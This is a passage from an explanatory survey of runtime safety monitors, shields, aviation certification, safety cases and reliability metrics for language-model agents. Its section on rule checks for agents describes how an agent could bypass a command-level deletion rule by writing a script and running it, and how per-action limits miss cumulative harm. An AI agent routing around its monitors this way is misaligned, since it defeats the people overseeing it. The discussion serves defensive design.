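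Sources disagree about whether Simplex or a filter runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that Simplex can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth between controllers, and recommend filters for a smoother response. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a drawback of filters and prefers Simplex for computers with limited capacity. Engineers can reduce chatter in Simplex by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

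### Shielding

A shield applies the same idea to discrete actions and to rules in temporal logic. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute it from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the task as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. A program starts with all states that obey the rule and repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead to a forbidden or already removed state. The shield then permits only actions certain to lead to a remaining state.

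Suppose the delivery robot's charger is in room A, a move uses 4 or 5 units of charge depending on the floor, and waiting uses 1. The battery must never run flat outside A. The robot leaves A with 10 units and reaches C with 5 or 6. The shield blocks the move from C to B because the two moves back to A could take 10 units. With 6 units the robot may wait in C once, and with 5 it has to return. The robot never gets stranded, but it can't deliver a sample to B without a larger battery or another charger.

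A shield can give the planner a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can replace an unsafe choice afterwards. It can also protect a policy during training. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the rule and the simplified model, not on the size of the policy. However, the model has to include everything the environment might do. If it leaves out a damaged floor that can make a move use 6 units, the robot may arrive in C with 4 units and be unable to return. Marzari and colleagues add that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly on small, discrete tasks.

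### Hard cases

An aircraft cannot stop in midair. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that end in a safe repeating path instead, such as a circle clear of terrain or, for a spacecraft, a safe orbit. An aircraft can circle only while its fuel lasts, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while enough fuel remains to reach a runway. The fallback must then include a landing, which is much harder to verify than braking. Remote Agent's team had an easier case, because they could stop the experiment while the spacecraft remained healthy.

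*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design for drones in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. The design protects against errors in the complex controller but not in the data. If the car's scanner reports 60 m when the obstacle is 30 m away, the monitor lets the planner continue although a crash is already unavoidable. Adding 3 m to the limit easily handles a known measurement error of up to 3 m. For larger faults, the monitor needs a second sensor that works differently, or a way to detect that the first one has failed.

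A fallback controller can turn a sensor fault into an accident. The F-16's ground-avoidance system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. With a faulty navigation unit, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The designers therefore made the system disable automatic recovery whenever a supporting subsystem fails, which also leaves the pilot without its protection.

A software crash can disable the monitor as well as the planner. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the fallback controller and decision module run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the planner, a fault in that system can stop them.

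A larger safety margin catches more dangers but also interrupts more harmless actions. If engineers set the car's limit at 82 m to allow for wet roads, the car will brake on dry roads for many obstacles that the planner would have avoided comfortably. People may then switch the protection off. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so.

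The designers responded by ranking "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery would not disturb an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

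**Conflicting fallbacks.** An aircraft may have one monitor to keep it from hitting the ground and another to keep it out of a restricted area. If both detect a danger, pulling up may prevent a crash but take the aircraft into the restricted area. One NASA design responds to the most critical danger first, even though the aircraft may then break the other limit. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it would take more work to build and verify.

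A monitor that checks each action separately cannot prevent harm that builds up over many actions. If a software agent may make payments of up to $100 without approval, fifty permitted payments can cost $5,000, so the monitor has to keep a running total. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields can enforce such rules because temporal logic describes whole histories, for example that a valve stays open for at least three seconds after opening. But someone has to anticipate which totals to track. A limit on payments does not restrict how many customer records the agent copies, and a limit for each agent does not cap the total if ten agents share the work.

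### Earth Observing One and the F-16

The autonomy software on the Earth Observing One satellite analysed images on board and changed the plan to take more pictures of interesting events. NASA intended the software, which had over 100,000 lines of code, as a six-month demonstration, but it ran the satellite until 2017.

According to Chien, a safety review studied more than 80 ways incorrect operation could damage the spacecraft. The team could then enforce flight rules, the limits that protect a spacecraft, in five layers: operating procedures, the planner, the executive, the basic flight software and the hardware. If the planner scheduled a forbidden activity, a lower layer could still block it.

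The layers were not fully independent, because a program generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's descriptions of activities and resources. Like a plan validator, these generated checks can catch a planner that violates its model, but not an error in the model. Chien calls the layered design very effective but gives no figures for how often a layer stopped a bad command. The long operating record is therefore good evidence that the layers worked as a whole, but only weak evidence of how much any one layer contributed.

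The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides more direct evidence. It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of the F-16 accidents in which a controllable aircraft hits the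 ground. Such accidents cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the system was still in service in 2026 and that technicians were expanding and upgrading it.

These saves show that a simple monitor and one standard manoeuvre can rescue a system with an unverified main controller. However, that controller was a human pilot, and pilots rarely steer towards the ground. An autonomous planner that repeatedly pushed against the monitor's limits would be a much harder test. The laboratory that reports the saves also helped develop the system. A count of saves also leaves out missed collisions and false recoveries.

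### Safety layers for robot policies

Recent robot policies are too large to verify, which makes a separate safety layer attractive. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, including many such layers. In one, every planned movement ends with braking to a stop, so the robot can safely finish its previous movement if the planner finds no new one that passes the check. Another lets a robot arm move only if it can come to rest before a nearby person could reach it. In simulation, this layer also improved the policy, because collisions no longer cut training runs short.

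The guarantees weaken when a neural network also supplies the safety layer. One method derives a barrier function from a policy's value function, which measures how well the policy will do from each state. The proof applies to the exact value function, but the robot uses a neural network that approximates it. Like other learned barrier functions, this approximation needs separate verification, which Wan and colleagues point out was missing from the original experiments. Later work supplied a theorem for sufficiently close approximations.

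Cameras create a similar gap. The SafeManip benchmark checks a robot's movements against temporal rules by reading exact positions from the simulator, but a real robot has to estimate them from images. Some researchers add a bound on the estimation error to the safety calculation, but the bound holds only with high probability and only in conditions close to the training data.

### Rule checks on language-model agents

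Developers can put a similar layer between a language model and its tools. A program checks each proposed command against a set of rules, then runs it, blocks it or asks a person. Offering the agent only permitted tools corresponds to a shield that acts before the agent chooses, and blocking a command to one that acts afterwards.

Refusing a command is often, but not always, a safe fallback. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving a database, it may leave the data in two incompatible versions. The monitor would have to check beforehand that the agent can finish the move or undo it, just as the car's monitor checks that braking will still work.

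Predicting a command's effects is harder than predicting a car's position. If a rule forbids deleting files outside a project folder, an agent can still write a script that deletes them and then ask to run it. Checking only the command "run script" would miss the violation. Operating system file permissions are more reliable here because they apply to the deletion itself, however the agent causes it.

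Language models can also write the checks. In Code-as-Monitor, by Wan and colleagues, a model that handles text and images writes a program to monitor a robot's task. The system confirms that the program runs, but not that it checks what the task requires. In Text2Motion, a language model proposes a sequence of robot skills, and a separate test estimates whether the robot can carry it out. The test catches impossible plans before the robot moves, but not harmful plans that the robot can carry out.

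### Who checks the monitor?

Marzari and colleagues object that learned certificates only shift the verification work, and the same objection applies to monitors. Engineers no longer have to verify the planner, but they must verify the monitor, the fallback, and the model that predicts what the fallback can do, since a wrong braking figure in the monitor is as dangerous as one in the planner.

Hobbs and colleagues reply that verifying the monitor is usually less work than verifying the planner, because the monitor can ignore the planner's other aims, such as speed and comfort. The work does not get harder as the planner grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they replace the planner. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend having some confidence in the planner itself, and advise against a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole task, since the extra parts can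 fail too.

The reply is convincing for the car because its monitor needs only a short formula, a few measurable quantities and a reliable distance sensor. These are far easier to check than a driving policy with billions of parameters. The reply is less convincing where harm is hard to define, as for the robot told to put a cup somewhere safe or a software agent told not to damage a customer's business. Building a monitor for such tasks may be as hard as verifying the planner.

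## Certification and safety cases

Engineers who verify a monitor and its fallback decide for themselves when they have done enough, but an airliner may not carry passengers until a certification authority agrees. The authority decides whether the evidence as a whole is good enough for a stated use. That evidence includes proofs and test results, but they don't determine how much evidence is enough.

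Engineers can prove that a delivery robot's battery will last if no move uses more than 5 units of energy. A certifier would want to know who measured the energy used by each move, on which floors and with what load, and whether the robot in the building runs the software that the engineers checked. The certifier can then accept the robot, reject it, or accept it on conditions, such as keeping it off ramps.

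### How aviation certifies software

An aircraft maker presents evidence that a new type of aircraft meets the regulations, and the aviation authority issues a type certificate once it is satisfied with the evidence. For software, the evidence usually follows DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. Authorities in the United States and Europe accept the standard as one way to comply with their rules.

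The process starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft can fail and rate the worst effect of each failure. That rating sets the software's assurance level, and the level sets how many objectives the developers have to meet:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
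| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The DO-178C levels prescribe how carefully developers must work, because testing cannot confirm a target of one failure in a billion hours. Meeting all 71 objectives is good evidence of careful work, but it does not give a failure probability.

Much of the work consists of tracing. Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Suppose the delivery robot must not start a move with less than 4 units of charge or with the door closed. The code might be:

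```
if charge >= 4 and door_open:
    start_move()
```

At level C, the tests must execute every statement, which takes one test with enough charge and an open door. At level B, they must also make the whole condition false at least once, which takes a second test. At level A, they must show that each part of the condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: one with enough charge and an open door, one with only the charge too low, and one with only the door closed.

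Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests executed. If a line never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program does something no requirement calls for. Tracing code to requirements can therefore reveal unintended behaviour as well as missing features.

The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal methods such as model checking. They have to show that the method is sound, state its assumptions, and still run some tests on the flight computer.

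### Model checking an unmanned aircraft

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues tried out this kind of evidence on a simulated aircraft. British guidance expected unmanned aircraft to be as safe as manned ones and to behave equivalently, so the researchers checked whether the program replacing the pilot obeyed rules written for human pilots. They could use the model checker AJPF because the program is a belief-desire-intention agent.

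They verified 23 properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air, and fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. One rule requires two aircraft that meet head-on to turn right. The property for it is

□(B intruder → ◇B avoiding),

where B means "the agent believes". Whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it must eventually believe it is in its avoidance mode. The formula mentions neither the turn nor its direction, and it sets no deadline. Webster and colleagues assume that the sensors are accurate, that the route planner always finds a way around other aircraft, and that the flight controls follow the route. The planner itself was thus outside the check. The same formula also stands for two other collision rules, so the 23 properties are fewer than 23 separate results.

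Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. Checking it required a model with positions and speeds, in which a single intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude. AJPF confirmed that the rule held for sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, tested in one-metre steps.

The researchers then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the smallest distance between the aircraft was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly. After the researchers added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second to the model, its smallest distance fell to 929 feet.

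Both distances are well above 500 feet, but the model overestimated the separation, which is the dangerous direction for an error. If it had given 780 feet, the rule would have held in the model, but an error of the same size would have brought the simulated aircraft within 471 feet of each other. Finding the error required comparing the model with the simulation.

Model checking also found a bug that the simulated flights had missed. The agent received its fuel level at three points in the mission but deleted the old value at only two of them. It could then hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. The aircraft always had plenty of fuel in the simulations, so the bug never caused a wrong decision there.

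The study is a proof of concept. It leaves out a remote pilot, who could override the agent, and it assumes that the formulas express the rules correctly. AJPF would also need tool qualification before an authority could accept its results. Tool qualification assesses whether a tool is reliable enough for its results to count as evidence.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly holds that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. This would favour a planner that sends every plan through a separate validator, because only the validator would then need qualification.

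### Where a learned policy breaks the trace

The tiny policy that had to turn for every reading from 0.4 to 0.9 calculates its score for turning as ReLU(2x − 0.5). The 0.5 came from training and doesn't correspond to any part of that requirement, so a reviewer cannot tell whether it is right or whether it also causes behavior nobody asked for.

Test coverage also becomes meaningless for neural networks. If the source code computes ReLU as a maximum, it has no branches, so a single test executes all of it and satisfies even the level A criterion. This holds even for a network with a billion parameters.

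*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, from the engineering standards body SAE International, analyses why developers cannot reliably use existing aviation standards for machine learning. SAE International works on this subject with EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards. Their joint committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), attribute the problem to the low-level design, which a machine produces and engineers cannot trace directly to what the aircraft needs.

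The proposed substitute is learning assurance, in which engineers trace requirements to the training data and to performance on separate test data. If the robot must work at night, they show that the data include enough night-time images and measure how well the network handles night-time images not used in training. This evidence is useful, but suitable data do not guarantee that the network has learned the required behavior. For a small network, a verifier can provide part of that guarantee by proving the requirement directly, as it did for the tiny policy.

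A symbolic planner fits the older pattern better because engineers can trace a precondition such as "battery at least 4" to a requirement and question it. However, no single line of the search code determines which plan the planner produces.

### Machine learning in aviation in late 2026

EASA sorts AI into four levels by the role of the human user. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems can decide and act under human oversight. At Level 3, people intervene little or not at all in real time. A planner that flies an aircraft without human monitoring would be Level 3.

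EASA began with the lower levels, publishing a concept paper in March 2024 that gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover the same two levels and only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI left for later.

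In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds guidance on Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. It is not binding.

Binding rules will take longer. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled two more AI proposals, for the first and fourth quarters of 2026, and listed an opinion, the stage at which the agency sends draft rules to the European Commission. It included no final AI decision for 2026. In its account for a September conference, EASA still presented the November 2025 specifications as a proposal.

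The scope of the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, depends on learning method and failure severity, not on autonomy. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards. Developers may not use it above level C, which excludes software whose failure could itself be hazardous or catastrophic. It also does not cover information security or human factors.

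The limit at level C may be less restrictive than it seems, because aviation's guidelines for whole systems let engineers assign a component a lower level if an independent component protects against its failures. A learned controller might therefore qualify even where a crash is possible, provided that a conventionally developed monitor protects against its failures and is assigned the higher level.

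The draft also changes what counts as correct. Under DO-178C, any behaviour that breaks a requirement is a defect that developers must fix or justify. The committee instead treats safety in machine learning as performance above agreed thresholds, with some errors accepted. A network that misses one obstacle in a thousand may therefore meet its specification, and the rest of the aircraft has to compensate for the misses.

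The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more until mid-September of that year. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 but warned that the schedule could change, and it is unclear whether it met that date. Reinforcement learning will be covered later, and EUROCAE lists a draft study of the standard's gaps in that area, due in June 2027.

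The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and building on industry standards, but does not set levels of autonomy. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, so a company cannot get a system approved by following it.

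There is still no finished aviation standard for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which include many of the policies researchers try to verify, or for language-model agents. An authority could, however, agree on special conditions with an individual applicant.

### Self-certification and approval on the road

In the United States, the maker certifies that a new car meets federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the car before it goes on sale. The standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and do not test how driving software makes decisions. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Some states add their own requirements. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

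The European Union uses type approval, which means an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires makers to submit a description of the driving system and evidence that it is safe. The authority assesses this material, audits how the company manages safety, and arranges tests on tracks and public roads.

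Self-certification lets companies introduce and improve systems quickly, but a weakness in the driving software may be discovered only on public roads. Under an approval system, an outside authority examines the software earlier. But approval would not necessarily have prevented the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall, because a software update introduced it to cars already in service. The authority can catch such a fault only if it also examines updates and checks the affected behaviour.

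ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from vehicles that work as designed. For example, a working scanner may be unable to detect a thin cable, and a search for faults would not reveal the problem. The standard divides situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers make the known hazardous situations safer and look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They can never show that they have found them all, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

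### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep logs, and give users adequate instructions. They also have to make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no general failure rate and requires no proof. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, providers may assess their own compliance, so the process is closer to self-certification than to aviation's type certification.

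The EU postponed these duties in an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. For aircraft and cars, lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for those sectors. EASA's proposals are meant to do this for aviation.

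### Building a safety case

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products from 2020, requires developers to write a safety case and lists the subjects the case must address. It sets no required mileage or pass mark. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

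The delivery robot needs one for the corridor with the open stairwell. A first version might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will not fall down the stairwell during deliveries. |
| Argument | The stairwell is 1.5 m from the planned line. If no step pushes the robot more than 0.1 m sideways, it stays within 0.5 m of the line. |
| Evidence for the distance | The barrier proof for the robot's policy |
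| Evidence for the push | 10,000 measured steps, with a largest push of 0.07 m |
| Doubt | The engineers measured on a dry floor, but cleaners wet the corridor every evening. |

The proof and the measurements are correct, but the claim does not follow from them, because deliveries continue in the evening. The engineers could measure again on a wet floor, or they could restrict the robot to dry floors, which would narrow the claim and make it depend on staff following the rule.

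Suppose the largest push on the wet floor is 0.18 m, which makes the original assumption false. The engineers repeat the proof for pushes of up to 0.2 m and find that the robot stays within 1 m of the line. A reviewer then points out that the proof treats the robot as a point. The robot is half a metre wide, so its outer wheel can be 1.25 m from the line, which still leaves 0.25 m to the edge.

The proof also requires that no push ever exceeds the limit, which is harder to establish. If the steps are independent, 10,000 steps without such a push show, by the zero-failure calculation and with 95% confidence, only that these pushes occur in fewer than about 3 steps in 10,000. The engineers could add a physical barrier, such as a railing, or argue that one larger push would not carry the robot over the edge. A certifier would have to decide whether the barrier or the argument is enough.

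### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. She recommended that engineers instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, had missed the danger. One reason was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

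Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focused on the main risks, and usable by the people who operate the equipment. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes another remedy. It recommends that people writing a safety case actively search for reasons why its argument might fail, such as the wet floor, and record these "defeaters" in the case along with the answers to them.

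Defenders can also reply that other methods are open to the same bias. A tester who expects a program to work may choose easy tests, and a developer can check off 71 objectives without asking whether the requirements make sense. A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge.

That reply is reasonable, but it does not show that recording doubts works. An author who believes the robot is safe may list only doubts that are easy to answer. The doubt about wet floors would probably come from someone who knows the cleaners' schedule. Recording doubts therefore depends on reviewers who know the system's real conditions of use, have a reason to look for problems, and can delay approval if they find any.

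### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable general-purpose models use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of frontier developers excludes companies that build products on these models. But the danger from a software agent depends partly on the tools and permissions those companies give it, so a safety case for the model cannot replace one for the product.

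The definition Feakins and colleagues use also refers to a given context. An aircraft or a delivery robot has stated conditions of use, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered. A safety case for such a model has to either restrict its uses or rely on safeguards that work across all of them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* includes training in its definition of development, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) focuses on training. A safety case for training is difficult to make because the model keeps changing, and evidence about one version may not apply to a later one. The argument would have to rely on things that stay fixed, such as limits on what the model can reach from the training environment, or on checks that engineers repeat during the run.

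OpenAI's paper proposes working towards safety cases for training runs, but it does not establish that any particular run was safe. That would take a completed case for a named run, with evidence for each claim and a reviewer outside the company who could stop the run. No authority can refuse to certify a training run in the way that EASA can refuse to certify an aircraft type.

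## Measuring the reliability of language-model agents

Suppose a company tests two language-model agents, and each succeeds in 50% of its runs. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails at the other half, so the company can give it the tasks it solves and leave the rest to people. The second has a 50% chance of success each time it attempts any task, so the company cannot divide the work this way.

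An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half has the same 50% average success rate as an agent that succeeds in half of its runs on every task. A measure called outcome consistency distinguishes the two. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a particular task. The first agent scores 1 because p is either 1 or 0 on every task, and the second scores 0 because p is always 0.5.

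Two other measures describe repeated use. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If runs are independent, a task with success rate p has

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ,

and an agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per run | 50% | 50% |
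| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |

An agent that succeeds on only some runs is still useful if a quick check can pick out a good one, as a plan validator does when a language model writes several plans. When every run counts, as in paying refunds, the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run of every task, and the runs are independent, its pass^8 is only about 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 90%.

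*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all k independent attempts, along with a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. After each conversation, a program compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Agents have since become much more accurate, but whether their reliability has improved as much is disputed.

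### Why the methods for planners do not carry over

A validator could check the PDDL plans that language models wrote because the PDDL files specified every action's preconditions and effects. An agent that answers customers or repairs code usually has no such file. Its tools also allow more actions than anyone could list, since a web browser can open any page and a command line can run any program.

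People give language-model agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves part of the specification unwritten. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a shared folder probably doesn't want it to delete the only copy of a contract, but hasn't said so. Rule checks during operation can block some unwanted commands, if someone has thought of the rule.

An agent's runs on the same task vary. A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable word, but runs can still differ. Servers process several requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which a processor adds numbers. Because the processor rounds each sum, the result can change slightly. If this difference changes one word early in a run, the agent may then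 take quite different actions.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why the classical definition of reliability is hard to apply to agents. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This requires an agreed meaning of "failure", a known distribution of tasks and limits on the conditions of use, none of which exists yet for agents. For example, an airline's agent might change a booking correctly but skip the identity check, and a test that examines only the database would count this as a success.

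### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose measuring several kinds of behaviour separately. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task end alike |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
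| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | How well success survives simulated tool failures |
| | Environment | How well it survives changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | How well it survives reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
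| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The Princeton University team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. On the GAIA benchmark, the agents answered 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. On τ-bench, they handled 26 airline tasks.

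Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also reworded each task five ways, simulated tool failures and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken rules and how serious the violations were, so the safety scores depend on an older model's judgement.

Agents on the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* were modestly consistent, with outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. They tended to use the same types of action in each run (0.77 to 0.90) but in a less consistent order (0.58 to 0.78). The varying order makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to solve a task.

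Most agents handled tool failures and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect and sharply reduced the success of several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that misreads a GAIA task may start an entirely different search, while τ-bench leaves it few ways to go wrong.

Newer models were much better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. But it may report 80% for every task, so its users can't tell which fifth of the results to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, which solved 80% of its tasks, scored 0.54.

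Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong amount of money, such as an incorrect refund.

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score representing predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. If an agent does serious harm (severity 1) in 1% of tasks, its safety score is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, or 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, this harm would lower the total by only 0.0025. Even the separate safety score doesn't distinguish this agent from one that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks, which also gets 0.99.

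### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues plotted each model's overall reliability score against its release date and its accuracy (average success rate). They concluded that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. These gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Across the leaderboard's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so the more accurate agents are usually the more reliable ones. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is about how much each improves, and that comparison depends on the scale used. From the least to the most reliable agent, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. The contrast is smaller when measured by the remaining shortfall, since the failure rate falls by 70% and the distance from a perfect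 reliability score falls by 58%.

The choice of metrics affects the trend as well. The team designed them so that better accuracy would not automatically mean better reliability, but two of them still depend on accuracy:

- **Outcome consistency can fall as an agent improves.** An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs on every task scores 0.64. At 50% it scores 0, and at 90% it is back at 0.64. On the leaderboard, the least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that solves half its tasks has 0.55.
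- **The Brier score can rise without any better self-knowledge.** If an agent always reports 90% confidence, its score is 0.35 when it solves 20% of the tasks and 0.83 when it solves 80%.

The first effect can make progress in reliability look too slow, and the second can make it look too fast. Outcome consistency scores are also somewhat too high with only five runs per task. Five runs cannot split evenly, so a completely erratic agent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

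Most agents already score close to 1 on two of the three robustness metrics, so robustness has little room to improve. The test of tool failures may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, 20% of calls run into a fault, but the test program itself then tries to recover up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent as errors.

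Faulty tasks can distort the results too. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved predictability and safety for almost all agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

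On GAIA, the agents could originally find the answers in a file or on websites that published them. Better agents were probably better at finding these leaks, which would have exaggerated the growth in accuracy and therefore the lag. A missing software component also made the agents fail every task with an Excel file, and such failures count as perfectly consistent because they happen in every run. The team fixed these problems for the final version of the study.

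It also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The original formula gave 0 to any task whose runs disagreed, even if four of five succeeded. The corrected formula gives that task 0.36. The preprint's low consistency scores (30% to 75%) are therefore out of date.

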